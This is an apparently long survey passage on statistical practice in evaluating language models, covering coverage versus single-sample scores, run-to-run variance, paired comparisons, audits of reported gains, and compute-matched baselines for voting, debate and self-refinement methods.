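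The test can also detect real specialisation. Cakiroglu and colleagues trained one version more heavily on geometry and another on a broader set of visual mathematics problems. The gap was 5.4 points, compared with about 3 from noise, and none of the 2,000 shuffles produced one as large. But sending each problem to the version trained on its type did not help at a required success rate of 10%, and at 70% it added 1.9 points, with a confidence interval from 0 to 4.0.

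This bias appears when someone treats a high score in one batch of samples as evidence of how the same model will do in the next. Ordinary coverage with an accurate grader does not have it, because if one of 100 programs is correct, the user has a correct program.

### One answer, every time

All-k reliability puts an upper limit on the share of tasks that an agent can do dependably. In Yao and colleagues' τ-bench, the GPT-4o agent completed about 25% of retail tasks on all eight attempts. An agent with a 99% success rate on a task would complete it eight times in a row about 92% of the time, so the GPT-4o agent can have had a success rate of 99% or higher on at most 25/0.92, or 27%, of the tasks.

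Newer models can still be inconsistent on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam*, the Google benchmark by Kelly and colleagues, groups its 544 questions into 136 families, each with an original question and three variants that change details such as names, order or layout. The strictest score is the chance of answering all four questions correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row.

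The top five models scored 96% to 98% on a single try and averaged 86% when all 16 answers to a question had to be right. A drop is expected because 16 answers give many chances to fail. If every answer had the same independent 96.9% chance of being right, the five models' single-try average, all 16 would be right only about 60% of the time. The real figure is higher because the errors cluster on a few questions.

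GPT-6.2 Astra's all-four reliability on single questions almost equals its single-sample score, so nearly all of the fall in its score comes from the variants. It scored 92.4% on the strict measure. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed every time and half from questions it sometimes got right.

Kelly and colleagues also report a "reliability gap" of 7.6 to 80.1 points between the strict score and the chance of at least one correct answer among the 16. Some of this gap comes from the choice of upper score, which requires only one correct answer to any of four different questions. This is a very easy standard, and most models met it in every family.

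Some improvements show up in the strict score but not in coverage, the chance of at least one success. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned more before each answer, its strict score rose from 63.1% to 80.5%, while its coverage stayed near 100%. Extra reasoning helped much less on questions about images, and visual perception errors made up 73% of all wrong answers.

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had answered incorrectly during development, so these figures do not estimate how often models fail on everyday requests. People working without tools answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, which is lower than the best models' single-try scores. Nobody measured how consistently people answer the variants, so there is no human figure to compare with the 86%.

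### Matching the score to the use

The right score depends on who checks the output and how many attempts they get.

| Purpose | Suitable score | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Give a user one answer | Single-sample score | The test uses the same settings as the product |
| Complete a task correctly every time | All-k reliability | The test includes small variations of the task |
| Draw several samples and return one | Score of the selected output | The selector never sees the answer key |
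| Let a user or program check every output | Coverage | The checker is accurate and the user can afford $k$ samples |
| Compare which problems two models can solve | Coverage and Cover@τ together | Both models beat a guessing baseline and have enough room to finish |
| Send each problem to the best of several models | Score of the chosen model on new samples | The choice uses only information available before answering |

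Coverage can also help developers decide whether a model's own correct outputs would make useful training data. Those outputs need sound reasoning as well as a right final answer. If most of them resemble the successes Yona and colleagues found in Pythia-12B, training on them would reward bad reasoning.

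## How does averaging over runs change a comparison?

If one model scores 50% on a benchmark and another scores 55%, the second may be better. It may also have had luckier samples, or the questions may happen to suit it. Averaging over repeated runs reduces the effect of lucky samples, but not the effect of the choice of questions.

### Sampling error and question error

Suppose a benchmark has $M$ questions, a model answers question $i$ correctly with probability $p_i$, and researchers average $N$ runs. Zhang, Cai and Chen (2026), in *Beyond the Singular*, treat the questions as random draws from a larger set of possible questions. The variance of the average score is then

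$$\frac{1}{M}\left(\frac{\text{mean of }p(1-p)}{N}+\text{variance of }p\right)$$

The first term comes from sampling. One sample on a question is either right or wrong, with variance $p(1-p)$, and averaging $N$ samples divides that variance by $N$. The second term comes from the choice of questions and does not contain $N$. The square roots of these variances are standard errors, which give the typical distance between a measured score and the true one.

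The table gives errors in percentage points for a set of 30 questions, which is the size of one year's AIME competition. The mean $p(1-p)$ is 0.15 and the variance of $p$ is 0.10, which together imply an average score of 50%.

| Runs | Sampling error | Question error | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.1 | 5.8 | 9.1 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 5.8 | 6.8 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 5.8 | 6.0 |
| 64 | 0.9 | 5.8 | 5.8 |

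The first few runs help a lot, but going from 16 runs to 64 hardly changes the combined error.

Whether the question error matters depends on the claim. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, distinguish a model's score on a fixed benchmark from its score on the wider population of tasks. The fixed-benchmark score has no question error, so enough runs can make the estimate as precise as needed. For the wider population, the question error remains even if researchers know every $p_i$ exactly. The formula also assumes that the questions are independent draws from that population. Benchmark authors often pick questions deliberately or in related groups, and extra runs can't correct an unrepresentative set.

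Bay and Yearick express the same limit as an effective number of samples. Two samples on the same question tend to be right or wrong together, with a correlation $\rho$ equal to the variance of $p$ divided by $\mu(1-\mu)$, where $\mu$ is the average score. In the example, $\rho$ is 0.10/0.25, or 0.4. $N$ samples on each question are then worth

$$\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

samples on separate questions. Sixteen samples are worth 2.3, and no number is worth more than 2.5. For estimating general ability, unlimited runs on these 30 questions are therefore no better than a single run on 75 questions. Bay and Yearick describe this as a limit on scoring a benchmark, but it applies only to claims about the wider population.

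Zhang, Cai and Chen drew 50 samples per question from four open models on four benchmarks. For Qwen 2.5 7B on the 756 reasoning questions of MuSR, using 50 samples instead of one reduced the standard error from 1.82 points to 0.98. On MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,187 questions on academic subjects, the standard error fell only from 0.45 to 0.36. The repeated samples also helped the researchers find faulty questions. They picked out 18 GSM8K problems on which Llama 3.1 70B kept giving much the same answer but was nearly always marked wrong, and eight of these had a wrong answer key or an ambiguous question.

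### Comparing models question by question

Two models usually answer the same questions, and a hard question tends to lower both scores. A paired comparison subtracts one model's success rate from the other's on each question and then averages the differences, which removes the difficulty that the models share. The variance of that average is

$$\frac{1}{M}\left(\frac{\text{mean of }p_A(1-p_A)+\text{mean of }p_B(1-p_B)}{N}+\text{variance of }(p_A-p_B)\right)$$

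Suppose both models have the values from the 30-question example, and their success rates correlate at 0.9 across questions. The variance of $p_A-p_B$ is then 0.02, compared with 0.20 if the models had answered two unrelated sets of questions. The table gives the standard error of the difference, in points.

| Comparison | 1 run each | 16 runs each |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated sets of questions | 12.9 | 8.5 |
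| Same questions, paired | 10.3 | 3.6 |

Pairing reduces the error only a little with one run, because most of the error then comes from sampling, but by more than half with 16 runs. A true difference of 10 points between the models is about one standard error with one run each and 2.8 standard errors with 16 paired runs. Researchers commonly treat a difference of about two standard errors as statistically significant.

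Researchers can estimate the standard error by calculating the observed difference on each question and dividing the standard deviation of those differences by $\sqrt{M}$, where $M$ is the number of questions. The observed differences already contain sampling noise, so this standard error covers both that noise and the variation between questions.

With a single run of each model, only the questions that exactly one model solved help show which model is better. Suppose that, out of 500 questions, model A solves 20 that B fails, B solves 12 that A fails, and they agree on the other 468. A leads by 1.6 points. If the models were equally good, each of the 32 disagreements would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 20 to 12 would occur about 22% of the time. This calculation requires each model's result on every question, so it can't be done from two published averages.

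### How much single runs differ

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* measures run-to-run differences on the 500 software issues of SWE-bench Verified. It covers three models, each with two scaffolds, the programs that let a model read files and run commands. Each combination was run ten times at each of two temperatures, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the standard deviations ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points. Qwen3-32B with the R2E-Gym scaffold, for example, scored from 21.4% to 26.4%. A developer who ran this agent once before and once after a change that had no effect could have reported a 5-point gain.

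With the temperature set to zero, the same agent's scores still ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%, because rounding and the way servers group requests can change which token ranks highest. Small differences early in an attempt can also grow. In two temperature-zero runs on one issue, the first 93 tokens were identical. The agent then searched a single file in one run and eventually put its change in the wrong place, while in the other it searched the whole directory and fixed the issue.

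The spread between runs determines how many runs a comparison needs. If the standard deviation is $\sigma$ and the true difference is $\delta$, an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level requires about

$$15.7\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

runs of each agent. The table gives the study's figures for its lowest, median and highest standard deviations.

| True difference | $\sigma$ = 0.7 points | $\sigma$ = 1.5 points | $\sigma$ = 1.8 points |
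|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 runs | 36 runs | 51 runs |
| 2 points | 2 runs | 9 runs | 13 runs |
| 5 points | 1 run | 2 runs | 3 runs |

Large effects are easy to detect. With the nano-agent scaffold, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 increased the score of DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B with extra training in programming, from 20.4% to 31.4%.

These run counts apply to differences on the same 500 tasks. With R2E-Gym, DeepSWE-preview averaged 34.4% with a standard deviation of 1.5 points across runs. From these figures, the variance formula gives an error of about 1.5 points from the choice of tasks, which more runs don't reduce. For a claim about software issues in general, most of the benefit of averaging therefore comes from the first few runs.

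In one comparison, the choice of scaffold mattered much more than sampling. With nano-agent, the larger model, Devstral-2, scored 63.5% and DeepSWE-preview scored 31.4%. With R2E-Gym, they scored 34.9% and 34.4%. The lead fell from 32 points to half a point, and more runs with one scaffold would not have revealed this. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) models a leaderboard of nine benchmarks with separate terms for tasks, benchmarks and scaffolds. In that model, adding tasks averages out only the differences between tasks, and reducing the error from scaffolds requires testing more scaffolds.

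Sometimes runs differ by more than independent sampling allows. The mean of $p(1-p)$ can't exceed $\mu(1-\mu)$, so the standard deviation between independent runs is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{M}}$$

Llama 3.1 8B averaged 85.6% on the 1,319 GSM8K questions that Zhang, Cai and Chen used, which gives a limit of 0.97 points for the standard deviation between runs. The best and worst of 50 runs should differ by no more than about 4 or 5 points, but they differed by 18.6. On MMLU-Pro, the model's best and worst runs differed by 10.0 points, when about 2 would be expected. Qwen 2.5 7B stayed within the limits on both benchmarks. Some of the Llama runs must therefore have had a problem that affected many questions at once, such as a fault in extracting the answers.

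### Mathematics gains under repeated runs

In 2025, several groups reported that reinforcement learning had greatly improved small models at competition mathematics. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, retested those groups' models using the same hardware and software for all of them. They averaged ten runs on the smallest benchmarks and three on the others. On AIME, one extra correct answer raises a run's score by 3.3 percentage points.

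The table compares four of the trained models with their common starting model, a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The starting model averaged 28.7% on AIME 2024 and 22.3% on AIME 2025. The standard errors in brackets are calculated from the reported spread between runs and include only sampling error.

| Trained model | Gain on AIME 2024 | Gain on AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
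| Open-RS1 | +0.2 (2.4) | −1.0 (2.1) |
| STILL-3 | +6.0 (2.3) | +1.7 (2.6) |
| FastCuRL | +7.6 (2.0) | +4.7 (2.0) |
| DeepScaleR | +8.3 (2.6) | +8.0 (2.1) |

Open-RS's developers had reported gains of 10% to 15% on several benchmarks, but the retest found no significant improvement. Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that DeepScaleR was the only model trained from this starting point that improved substantially across benchmarks.

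Their evidence supports the other models slightly more than that conclusion suggests. One of their charts compares the gains with the spread of single runs of the starting model, but an average of ten runs varies less than a third as much. STILL-3's gain on AIME 2024 is 2.6 standard errors, so it is probably real on those 30 questions. The gain was much smaller on the next year's questions. Hochlehnert and colleagues see such drops as signs of overfitting, where training fits the older benchmark too closely. Question error could also explain part of the drop, since each year has only 30 questions.

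Repeated runs also confirmed some large gains. OpenThinker, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on written solutions from a stronger model, scored 30.5% on AIME 2024 and 26.0% on AIME 2025, compared with 12.3% and 7.3% for the standard instruct version of that Qwen model.

The same study found that one model's average score on AIME 2024 varied by up to 8 points across five computer clusters. If single runs have a standard deviation of 6 points, ten-run averages from five identical clusters would typically span about 4 points by chance, so hardware probably explains only part of the variation. But a new result and a published one may come from different hardware and software, and averaging more runs on one machine doesn't remove the effect of that difference.

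### Averages or coverage for ranking models

In *Don't Pass@k*, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) argue that coverage gives unstable rankings and should be replaced by averages with intervals. They ran 20 models 80 times on each of four sets of competition problems. They then resampled the runs for 11 of the models and recorded how many runs were needed before a ranking matched the one from all 80 runs and stayed the same.

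On problems from the HMMT tournament, the ranking by average score took about 44 runs to settle, compared with about 70 for the best of the coverage measures. On problems from a Brown University competition, the figures were 27 and 49. On AIME 2025, even the ranking by average score often failed to settle within 80 runs.

These tests used the ranking by average score as the reference. The results therefore show only that coverage is an inefficient way to find the model with the best single-sample score. Coverage could still be a good guide to which model solves the most problems in eight attempts, since the true rankings on these two measures can differ.

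For the intervals, Hariri and colleagues use a Bayesian estimate that starts by treating every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If a model solves a question $c$ times in $N$ runs, the estimated success rate is $(c+1)/(N+2)$. The uncertainty in the benchmark score has variance

$$\frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{(c_i+1)(N-c_i+1)}{(N+2)^2(N+3)}$$

These Bayesian estimates rank models in the same order as plain averages, because each benchmark score is the plain average pulled towards 50% by an amount that depends only on $N$. Their advantage is that the interval still has some width when a model gets every question right in one run, whereas a simple calculation from the observed variation gives a sampling error of zero. The Bayesian interval covers only sampling error on the given questions, so a claim about other questions needs a wider interval.

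Similar models are hard to separate, even with many runs. In a simulation with 30 questions, two models had true average scores of 60.8% and 62.1%. With 80 runs each, the better model ranked first 84% of the time, and reaching 95% confidence took about 199 runs. Hariri and colleagues advise against naming a winner when two models' uncertainty intervals overlap. This rule is stricter than a direct test of the difference. If two scores have equal standard errors, their 95% intervals stop overlapping at a gap of 3.9 standard errors, but a direct test finds a significant difference at 2.8.

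In *MaP*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025) make the opposite recommendation for a different task, tracking a model's progress during its initial training. They tested checkpoints, copies of the model saved along the way. Scores from neighbouring checkpoints can jump up and down even when the model is improving. They measured steadiness with a rank correlation that equals 1 if every later checkpoint scores higher than every earlier one and 0 if the order is random.

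| Score, from 16 samples per problem | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of one sample | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.72 |
| Coverage at 4 samples | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| Coverage at 16 samples | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.81 |

Coverage also better predicted results after further training. The researchers ranked 12 small models, gave each the same fine-tuning, and ranked them again. Half of the model pairs changed order with greedy scores, compared with 23% with coverage at 16 samples.

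The advantage was less consistent in another of their experiments, which compared the two scores for three model sizes on four benchmarks. Coverage at 16 samples was steadier in eight of the twelve comparisons and less steady in the other four. It was clearly worse on multiple-choice questions, because a model can guess the right option.

Wang, Tian and colleagues attribute the improvement to lower variance, but this holds only for problems that a model solves fairly often. When coverage at 16 is computed from just 16 samples, each problem yields a single yes or no. At a success rate of 50%, that result has a standard deviation of 0.4 points, compared with 12.5 for the average of the 16 samples. At a success rate of 10%, coverage is the noisier measure, with a standard deviation of 39 points compared with 7.5 for the average.

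Coverage may instead be steadier because it is less sensitive to some changes in the model. If a checkpoint often fails to use the required answer format and its success rate on a problem falls from 50% to 25%, its average score halves, but its coverage at 16 samples falls only from nearly 100% to 99%. Someone tracking what a half-trained model could learn to do may want to ignore that kind of change, but someone choosing a finished model to answer users would want to see it.

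### An audit of the ModeX results

Choi and Li tested ModeX, which picks a typical output from a group of similar ones, on 300 articles from CNN/DailyMail, the 164 problems of HumanEval and 300 problems from MATH-500. In the same results table, they report single-sample scores as averages over 16 runs with a standard deviation, but report scores for ModeX and the other selectors as single numbers with no measure of spread.

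The difference arises because 16 samples per problem give 16 single-sample scores but only one score for choosing among 16. Measuring the spread of that last score would take several separate pools of 16 samples for each problem.

In the table, ModeX raised Qwen2.5-7B's HumanEval score from a single-sample average of 69.89% to 75.61%, a gain of 5.7 points, or about nine problems. The main text gives ModeX's score as 78.66%, but in the table that figure belongs to ModeX-Lite, a variant that discards some samples before they are finished. If the selected results on different problems are independent, the standard error of ModeX's 5.7-point gain could be as high as 3.5 points, so the table alone isn't enough to rule out chance. With only four samples, ModeX scored 67.07%, below the single-sample average.

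The HumanEval baselines also have a larger problem. The table compares the reported spread between runs with the limit for independent sampling. The results for the two larger Qwen models come from the paper's appendix.

| Model | Average single-run score | Reported standard deviation | Limit for independent runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.89% | 3.59 | 3.58 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 18.29% | 15.22 | 3.02 |
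| Qwen2.5-14B | 30.41% | 13.25 | 3.59 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 28.28% | 18.11 | 3.52 |

CodeLlama's spread is about five times the limit, so something that affects many problems at once must have varied between its runs. The spreads of the two larger Qwen models also exceed the limit, and both models scored less than half as high as the 7-billion-parameter one. Even the smallest Qwen model's spread is at the limit, which independent runs would reach only if every problem were equally hard.

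One possible cause is formatting. The prompt asks for a short explanation, a marker, and then the complete program, and an output that breaks this pattern could fail the tests even if its code is correct. The paper's pseudocode also gives each sample its own prompt, so the instructions could differ between runs, although its theory assumes independent samples from one prompt. If formatting is the cause, part of ModeX's gain on code may come from avoiding badly formatted outputs rather than finding better programs. For CodeLlama, ModeX's score of 32.32% is within one standard deviation of the single-run average, so some single runs probably did as well.

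The evidence on summaries and mathematics is stronger. On summaries, ModeX raised Qwen's ROUGE-1 from 32.95 to 34.28, and the standard deviation across single runs was only 0.36. In mathematics, it raised Qwen's accuracy from 70.98% to 78.00% and Llama's from 38.75% to 49.33%. Those gains are about 2.9 and 3.6 standard errors, even assuming the widest spread that independent sampling allows. An appendix test of GPT-4 on AIME 2025 adds little evidence, because the gain from 20.42% to 30.00% is only about three problems.

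It is harder to tell whether ModeX beats other selectors. One baseline picks the output with the highest average token probability under the model. For Qwen with 16 samples, this baseline and ModeX have identical scores in five of the table's seven columns, including all four measures of summary quality. Two different selectors would almost never match to two decimal places on so many measures, so one row probably contains a copying error. The appendix repeats the ModeX figures, so the error is more likely in the baseline's row.

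The table also omits plain majority voting on mathematics, though a program can extract and count the final answers. In tests by Ontalvilla and colleagues, voting on extracted answers did better than comparing whole outputs. ModeX also compares whole outputs, so its gains on mathematics may be smaller than those from counting the answers in the same 16 samples.

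## What is a fair baseline for a method that draws many samples?

Developers often compare a new method with one sample from the same model. If the method generates eight times as much text as that sample, a higher score doesn't show that the method's idea helps, because a majority vote over eight ordinary samples would probably have scored higher too. A fairer test uses a compute-matched baseline, which is a simple method given the same compute.

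A method that draws many samples can beat a single sample and still lose to a simpler method that uses the same number of tokens. In *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026), a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 55.7% on 150 MATH-500 problems with one sample of about 550 tokens. Mirzaei also tested a debate, in which three copies of the model answered, read each other's answers, revised their own and then voted. The debate scored 64.0% but used 4,814 tokens per problem. A plain vote over just under nine independent samples used the same number of tokens and scored 66.4%.

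### Building the cost-matched curve

A vote can use any number of samples, so voting has a curve of accuracy against cost instead of a single score. Mirzaei builds the whole curve from one pool of samples:

1. Draw 16 independent samples for each question, and record the final answer and length of each.
2. For a vote of size $N$, pick $N$ of the 16 at random without replacement. Record whether their most common answer is right and how many tokens they contain in total.
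3. Repeat this 200 times for each question and average the results, which gives one point on the curve. Do the same for other values of $N$, from 1 to 16.
4. Run the new method on the same questions and count every token it generates, including critiques, rejected drafts and messages between agents.
5. Read the curve's accuracy at the method's own average cost, drawing a straight line between the two nearest points, and compare the two scores question by question.

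Suppose a pool for one question has five samples. Three give the correct answer, 12, and two give 7. A single sample is right 60% of the time. Seven of the ten ways to pick three samples include at least two 12s, so a majority vote of three is right 70% of the time. A vote of five is right 100% of the time, but this figure depends on a single vote because there is only one way to pick all five.

The curve is therefore least precise at its top end, where repeating the draws doesn't help. *Compute Aligned Training* (2026) uses 500 draws per question to estimate the results of votes of up to 128 samples from a pool of 128. When the vote size is 128, every draw contains the same samples. A pool larger than the biggest vote avoids this problem.

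The straight line in step 5 corresponds to a real system that uses the smaller vote on some randomly chosen questions and the larger vote on the rest. Voting curves usually flatten as they rise, so the line lies slightly below the true curve and slightly favours the new method.

The pool also has to be large enough to cover the new method's cost. A debate with $K$ agents and $T$ rounds makes $KT$ calls to the model, but it costs more than $KT$ samples because the agents read each other's answers. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, calculates that it uses as many tokens as

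$$KT+(T-1)K(K-1)r$$

independent samples, where $r$ is the share of a sample's tokens that are in the answer and not the prompt. The second term counts the answers that agents read after the first round. With five agents, three rounds and $r=0.5$, the debate makes 15 calls but costs as much as 35 samples.

### The 2024 study that matched budgets

Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024) argued in *Reasoning in Token Economies* that many reported gains came from larger budgets rather than better methods. They gave each method about 20 model calls or 10,000 tokens per question and tested it on five sets of mathematics, common-sense and multi-step questions. Their debate used 18 calls, with six agents answering in each of three rounds. They also tested Reflexion, in which a model judges its own answer, reflects on what went wrong and tries again. It used 19 calls for ten attempts and nine reflections.

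A vote with the same budget usually did better than both methods, and did about as well on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts. The debate's first round is identical to a vote over six independent samples, so the two score the same up to that point. After that, the debate improved more slowly than the vote, and its answers became less varied with each round. Independent samples stay varied, but agents that read each other's answers can settle on the same mistake.

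One method that did beat voting is Tree of Thoughts, which proposes several partial solutions, judges them and continues only from the promising ones. Wang, Jain and colleagues tested it on the Game of 24, where a player must combine four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. With GPT-4, it beat voting by a wide margin even on the same budget, because voting levelled off early, but with GPT-3.5 it lost by a wide margin.

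They also replaced the judge with one that chose at random. The Tree of Thoughts score fell steeply, so GPT-4's judgements were contributing to the result. In Reflexion, GPT-4's judgements were only slightly better than random ones. In a separate test on GSM8K, GPT-4 approved 99% of its correct answers but caught only 16% of its wrong ones, so it would have missed most of the answers that needed another try.

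The study's main weakness is its small size. It used 100 questions from each set and reported no confidence intervals. Mirzaei estimates that 95% intervals for the differences would have extended about 3 to 8 points either way, which is more than many of the differences themselves.

### The 2026 replication

Mirzaei repeated the comparison in July 2026 with Qwen2.5 models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The questions were 150 from GSM8K and 150 from MATH-500. Two of the seven methods wrote one answer with greedy decoding, either directly or after making a plan. The other five were:

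- Self-Refine, in which the model criticises and rewrites its answer three times
- Reflexion, which retries only if the model judges its answer wrong
- a forced version of Reflexion that always retries three times, which Mirzaei added
- best-of-8, in which the model reads eight of its own samples and picks one
- the three-agent debate

The table gives each method's score minus the score of a vote that used the same number of generated tokens, in percentage points. An asterisk marks a difference that was statistically significant after correcting for testing several methods on the same model and benchmark. Mirzaei ran only four of the methods on the largest model, which makes 36 comparisons.

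| Method | 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5B, MATH-500 | 3B, GSM8K | 3B, MATH-500 | 7B, GSM8K | 7B, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One greedy answer | +1.9 | +3.2 | −1.1 | +5.7 | −1.5 | −1.2 |
| Plan, then answer | −0.1 | −0.2 | −1.7 | +4.9 | – | – |
| Reflexion | +3.9 | +1.7 | −1.4 | −1.5 | – | – |
| Debate | −5.2 | −5.6 | −2.3 | −2.4 | – | – |
| Self-Refine | −6.3 | −6.3 | −4.7* | −5.1 | −3.6* | −6.3* |
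| Forced Reflexion | −5.0 | −9.0* | −5.3* | −4.2 | −5.5* | −10.1* |
| Best-of-8, model picks | −7.7* | −8.1* | −4.9 | −14.1* | −2.6 | −2.4 |

No method was reliably better than voting, and in ten of the 36 comparisons the method was reliably worse. All ten involved a model inspecting its own output. After a stricter correction across all the comparisons, only the two largest losses, 14.1 and 10.1 points, remained significant.

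The direction of the results is stronger evidence than the individual tests. Self-Refine, forced Reflexion and best-of-8 did worse than voting in all 18 comparisons. These comparisons are not independent, because they share questions and sample pools, so Mirzaei also counted each of the six combinations of model and benchmark once. In all six, every method that made repeated passes over its own work did worse than voting, which would happen by chance about 1 time in 64.

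Ordinary Reflexion's positive scores on the smallest model are misleading. The model judged its first answer correct on all 300 questions, so it never reflected or retried. Because it used little more compute than one sample, Mirzaei compared it with a baseline of little more than one sample. On MATH-500, the 3-billion-parameter model retried on 69% of questions and scored slightly below the vote. A method that decides when to act can therefore look efficient because it does nothing, and its developers should report how often it acts.

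The limit on output length also helped voting. Mirzaei stopped every output at 1,024 tokens, which cut off some long MATH-500 solutions before they reached an answer. A vote needs only some of its samples to finish, while a method with one final answer fails if that answer is cut off. Mirzaei repeated the analysis for the 7-billion-parameter model on the 109 MATH-500 problems where every method and every sample gave a readable answer. Best-of-8 went from 2.4 points behind the vote to 2.7 points ahead, which was statistically significant. Self-Refine was still 4.5 points behind, but the gap was no longer significant. The excluded problems were longer and harder than average, so neither analysis is clearly the right one.

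#### Choosing and counting on the same eight samples

Best-of-8 allows a cleaner test because Mirzaei could count the answers in the same eight samples the model had chosen from, so the two methods differ only in how they pick the final answer.

| Model and benchmark | Model picks | Vote | Vote's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 71.3% | 79.3% | 8.0 |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 46.7% | 58.0% | 11.3 |
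| 3B, GSM8K | 84.0% | 89.3% | 5.3 |
| 3B, MATH-500 | 52.0% | 69.3% | 17.3 |
| 7B, GSM8K | 90.7% | 92.7% | 2.0 |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 71.3% | 72.7% | 1.3 |

The vote's lead was significant for the two smaller models. For the largest model, the lead was only three questions on GSM8K and two on MATH-500, which could be chance. The smallest model was biased toward the first sample it read, picking it about three-quarters of the time.

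The gap closed mainly because the larger model agreed with the vote more often. The smallest model disagreed with the vote on 30 of the 150 GSM8K questions, and the largest on eight. When the largest model disagreed and exactly one of the two answers was right, the model's choice was right 20% of the time on GSM8K and 33% on MATH-500. It would have to be right in more than half of these cases to beat the vote. Agrawal and colleagues found that a larger judge, gpt-oss-120b, can do this, so Mirzaei's result doesn't extend to every judge.

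It also doesn't extend to every task. Self-Refine is designed largely for open-ended writing, where a critique can improve a text in many ways. A mathematical answer is either right or wrong, so rewriting a correct one can only make it worse.

### Debate and other multi-agent systems

Two studies from spring 2026 reached opposite conclusions about systems in which several copies of a model work together. They used different tasks, models, baselines and measures of cost.

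#### Evidence for multi-agent systems

*Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026) tested voting, debate and mixture-of-agents with Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro. Mixture-of-agents arranges copies of a model in layers. The copies in the first layer answer independently, those in each later layer read the previous layer's answers and write improved ones, and a final copy combines them.

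A single sample scored 64.3%. With up to about 20 times the compute, the best scores were 68.7% for voting, 70.0% for debate and 71.4% for mixture-of-agents. At similar compute, debate beat voting by 1.3 points and mixture-of-agents beat it by 2.7. Voting stopped improving after ten samples, while mixture-of-agents was still improving at its largest size of five copies and four layers.

Each score has a margin of error of about 3 points, but a paired comparison is more precise. The 2.7-point lead, which is 27 of the 1,000 questions, is significant if mixture-of-agents and voting differ in correctness on fewer than about 190 questions. That is plausible for two methods that use the same model. Debate's lead of 13 questions would be significant only if there were fewer than about 44 such differences, which is much less likely.

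These figures are also the best result for each method. Debate and mixture-of-agents had more chances of a lucky high score because each had two settings to vary, while voting had one. Wunderlich and colleagues recommend voting when the budget is no more than three times that of a single sample.

The same budget could also be used to run a larger model. None of the methods raised Llama 3.1 8B above 53%, while one sample from the 70-billion-parameter version scored 64.3% and used less compute than the most compute-intensive 8-billion-parameter systems.

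#### Evidence for a single agent

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) used one longer attempt as the baseline instead of a vote. It limited the total number of thinking tokens, which a model uses to reason before it answers. A single agent could use all of them, while a multi-agent system had to divide them among its agents. The paper tested five multi-agent designs and four models on two sets of questions that require combining several facts.

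| Limit on thinking tokens | Single agent | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 40.3% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 42.0% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 42.0% |

The scores are averages over the models and question sets. At 100 tokens, neither system had room for useful reasoning. The single agent's lead was largest at 1,000 tokens and almost disappeared at the highest limits, though it also used fewer thinking tokens than the multi-agent systems. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model in the study, however, debate scored 3 to 5 points higher than the standard single agent on the harder question set at every limit from 500 tokens up. Many of the confidence intervals overlapped.

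Tran and Kiela give a theoretical reason to expect a single agent to do well. If an agent receives only a message based on some text, the message can't contain more information about the answer than the text does, so a perfect reasoner would lose nothing by working from the full text alone. Real models don't use all the information in a long or confusing text, so splitting the work can still help. When Tran and Kiela replaced 30% of the text's tokens with random ones, a single agent did better than a chain of agents, but the chain did better when they replaced 70%.

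The theory also doesn't determine whether communication or voting works better with the same amount of computation, so this has to be measured. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi points out that a limited model can benefit from further computation on the same text even when it receives no new information, and communication is one way to use that computation.

#### The PACE analysis

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's November 2026 paper re-examined 516 multi-agent configurations from nine studies, including both of the studies above. In 318 cases, the original study had compared the same system with both a single greedy answer and a baseline that used several samples. The multi-agent system beat the greedy answer in 123 of these cases, but in 53 of those 123 it did not beat the sampled baseline. In most of those 53, its lead over the greedy answer was small enough to be noise.

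On average, the multi-agent systems scored 4.2 points lower than the sampled or budget-matched baselines. This average doesn't estimate how often such systems help in general, because six of the nine studies set out to check earlier claims critically, and one study supplied 180 of the configurations. It also includes many weak configurations that no developer would choose.

The paper adds an experiment on 250 MMLU-Pro questions with Llama 3.1 8B. A debate among five agents over three rounds took 15 calls and used about as many tokens as 22 samples. It scored 1.5 points below the voting curve, with a 95% interval from 6.5 points below to 3.5 above. A two-layer mixture-of-agents scored 7.2 points below the curve, with an interval from 2.8 to 11.8 points below.

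The mixture-of-agents result conflicts with the one from Wunderlich and colleagues. The smaller model, the different arrangement of layers and the different measure of computation may each explain part of the disagreement. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi counts a token the model reads the same as one it writes. Wunderlich and colleagues estimate computing time, and their formulas imply that writing a token takes about 12.5 times as long as reading one. Reading the long messages in a multi-agent system therefore adds much less to their total than it would to a token count.

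#### Systems designed by a program or by experts

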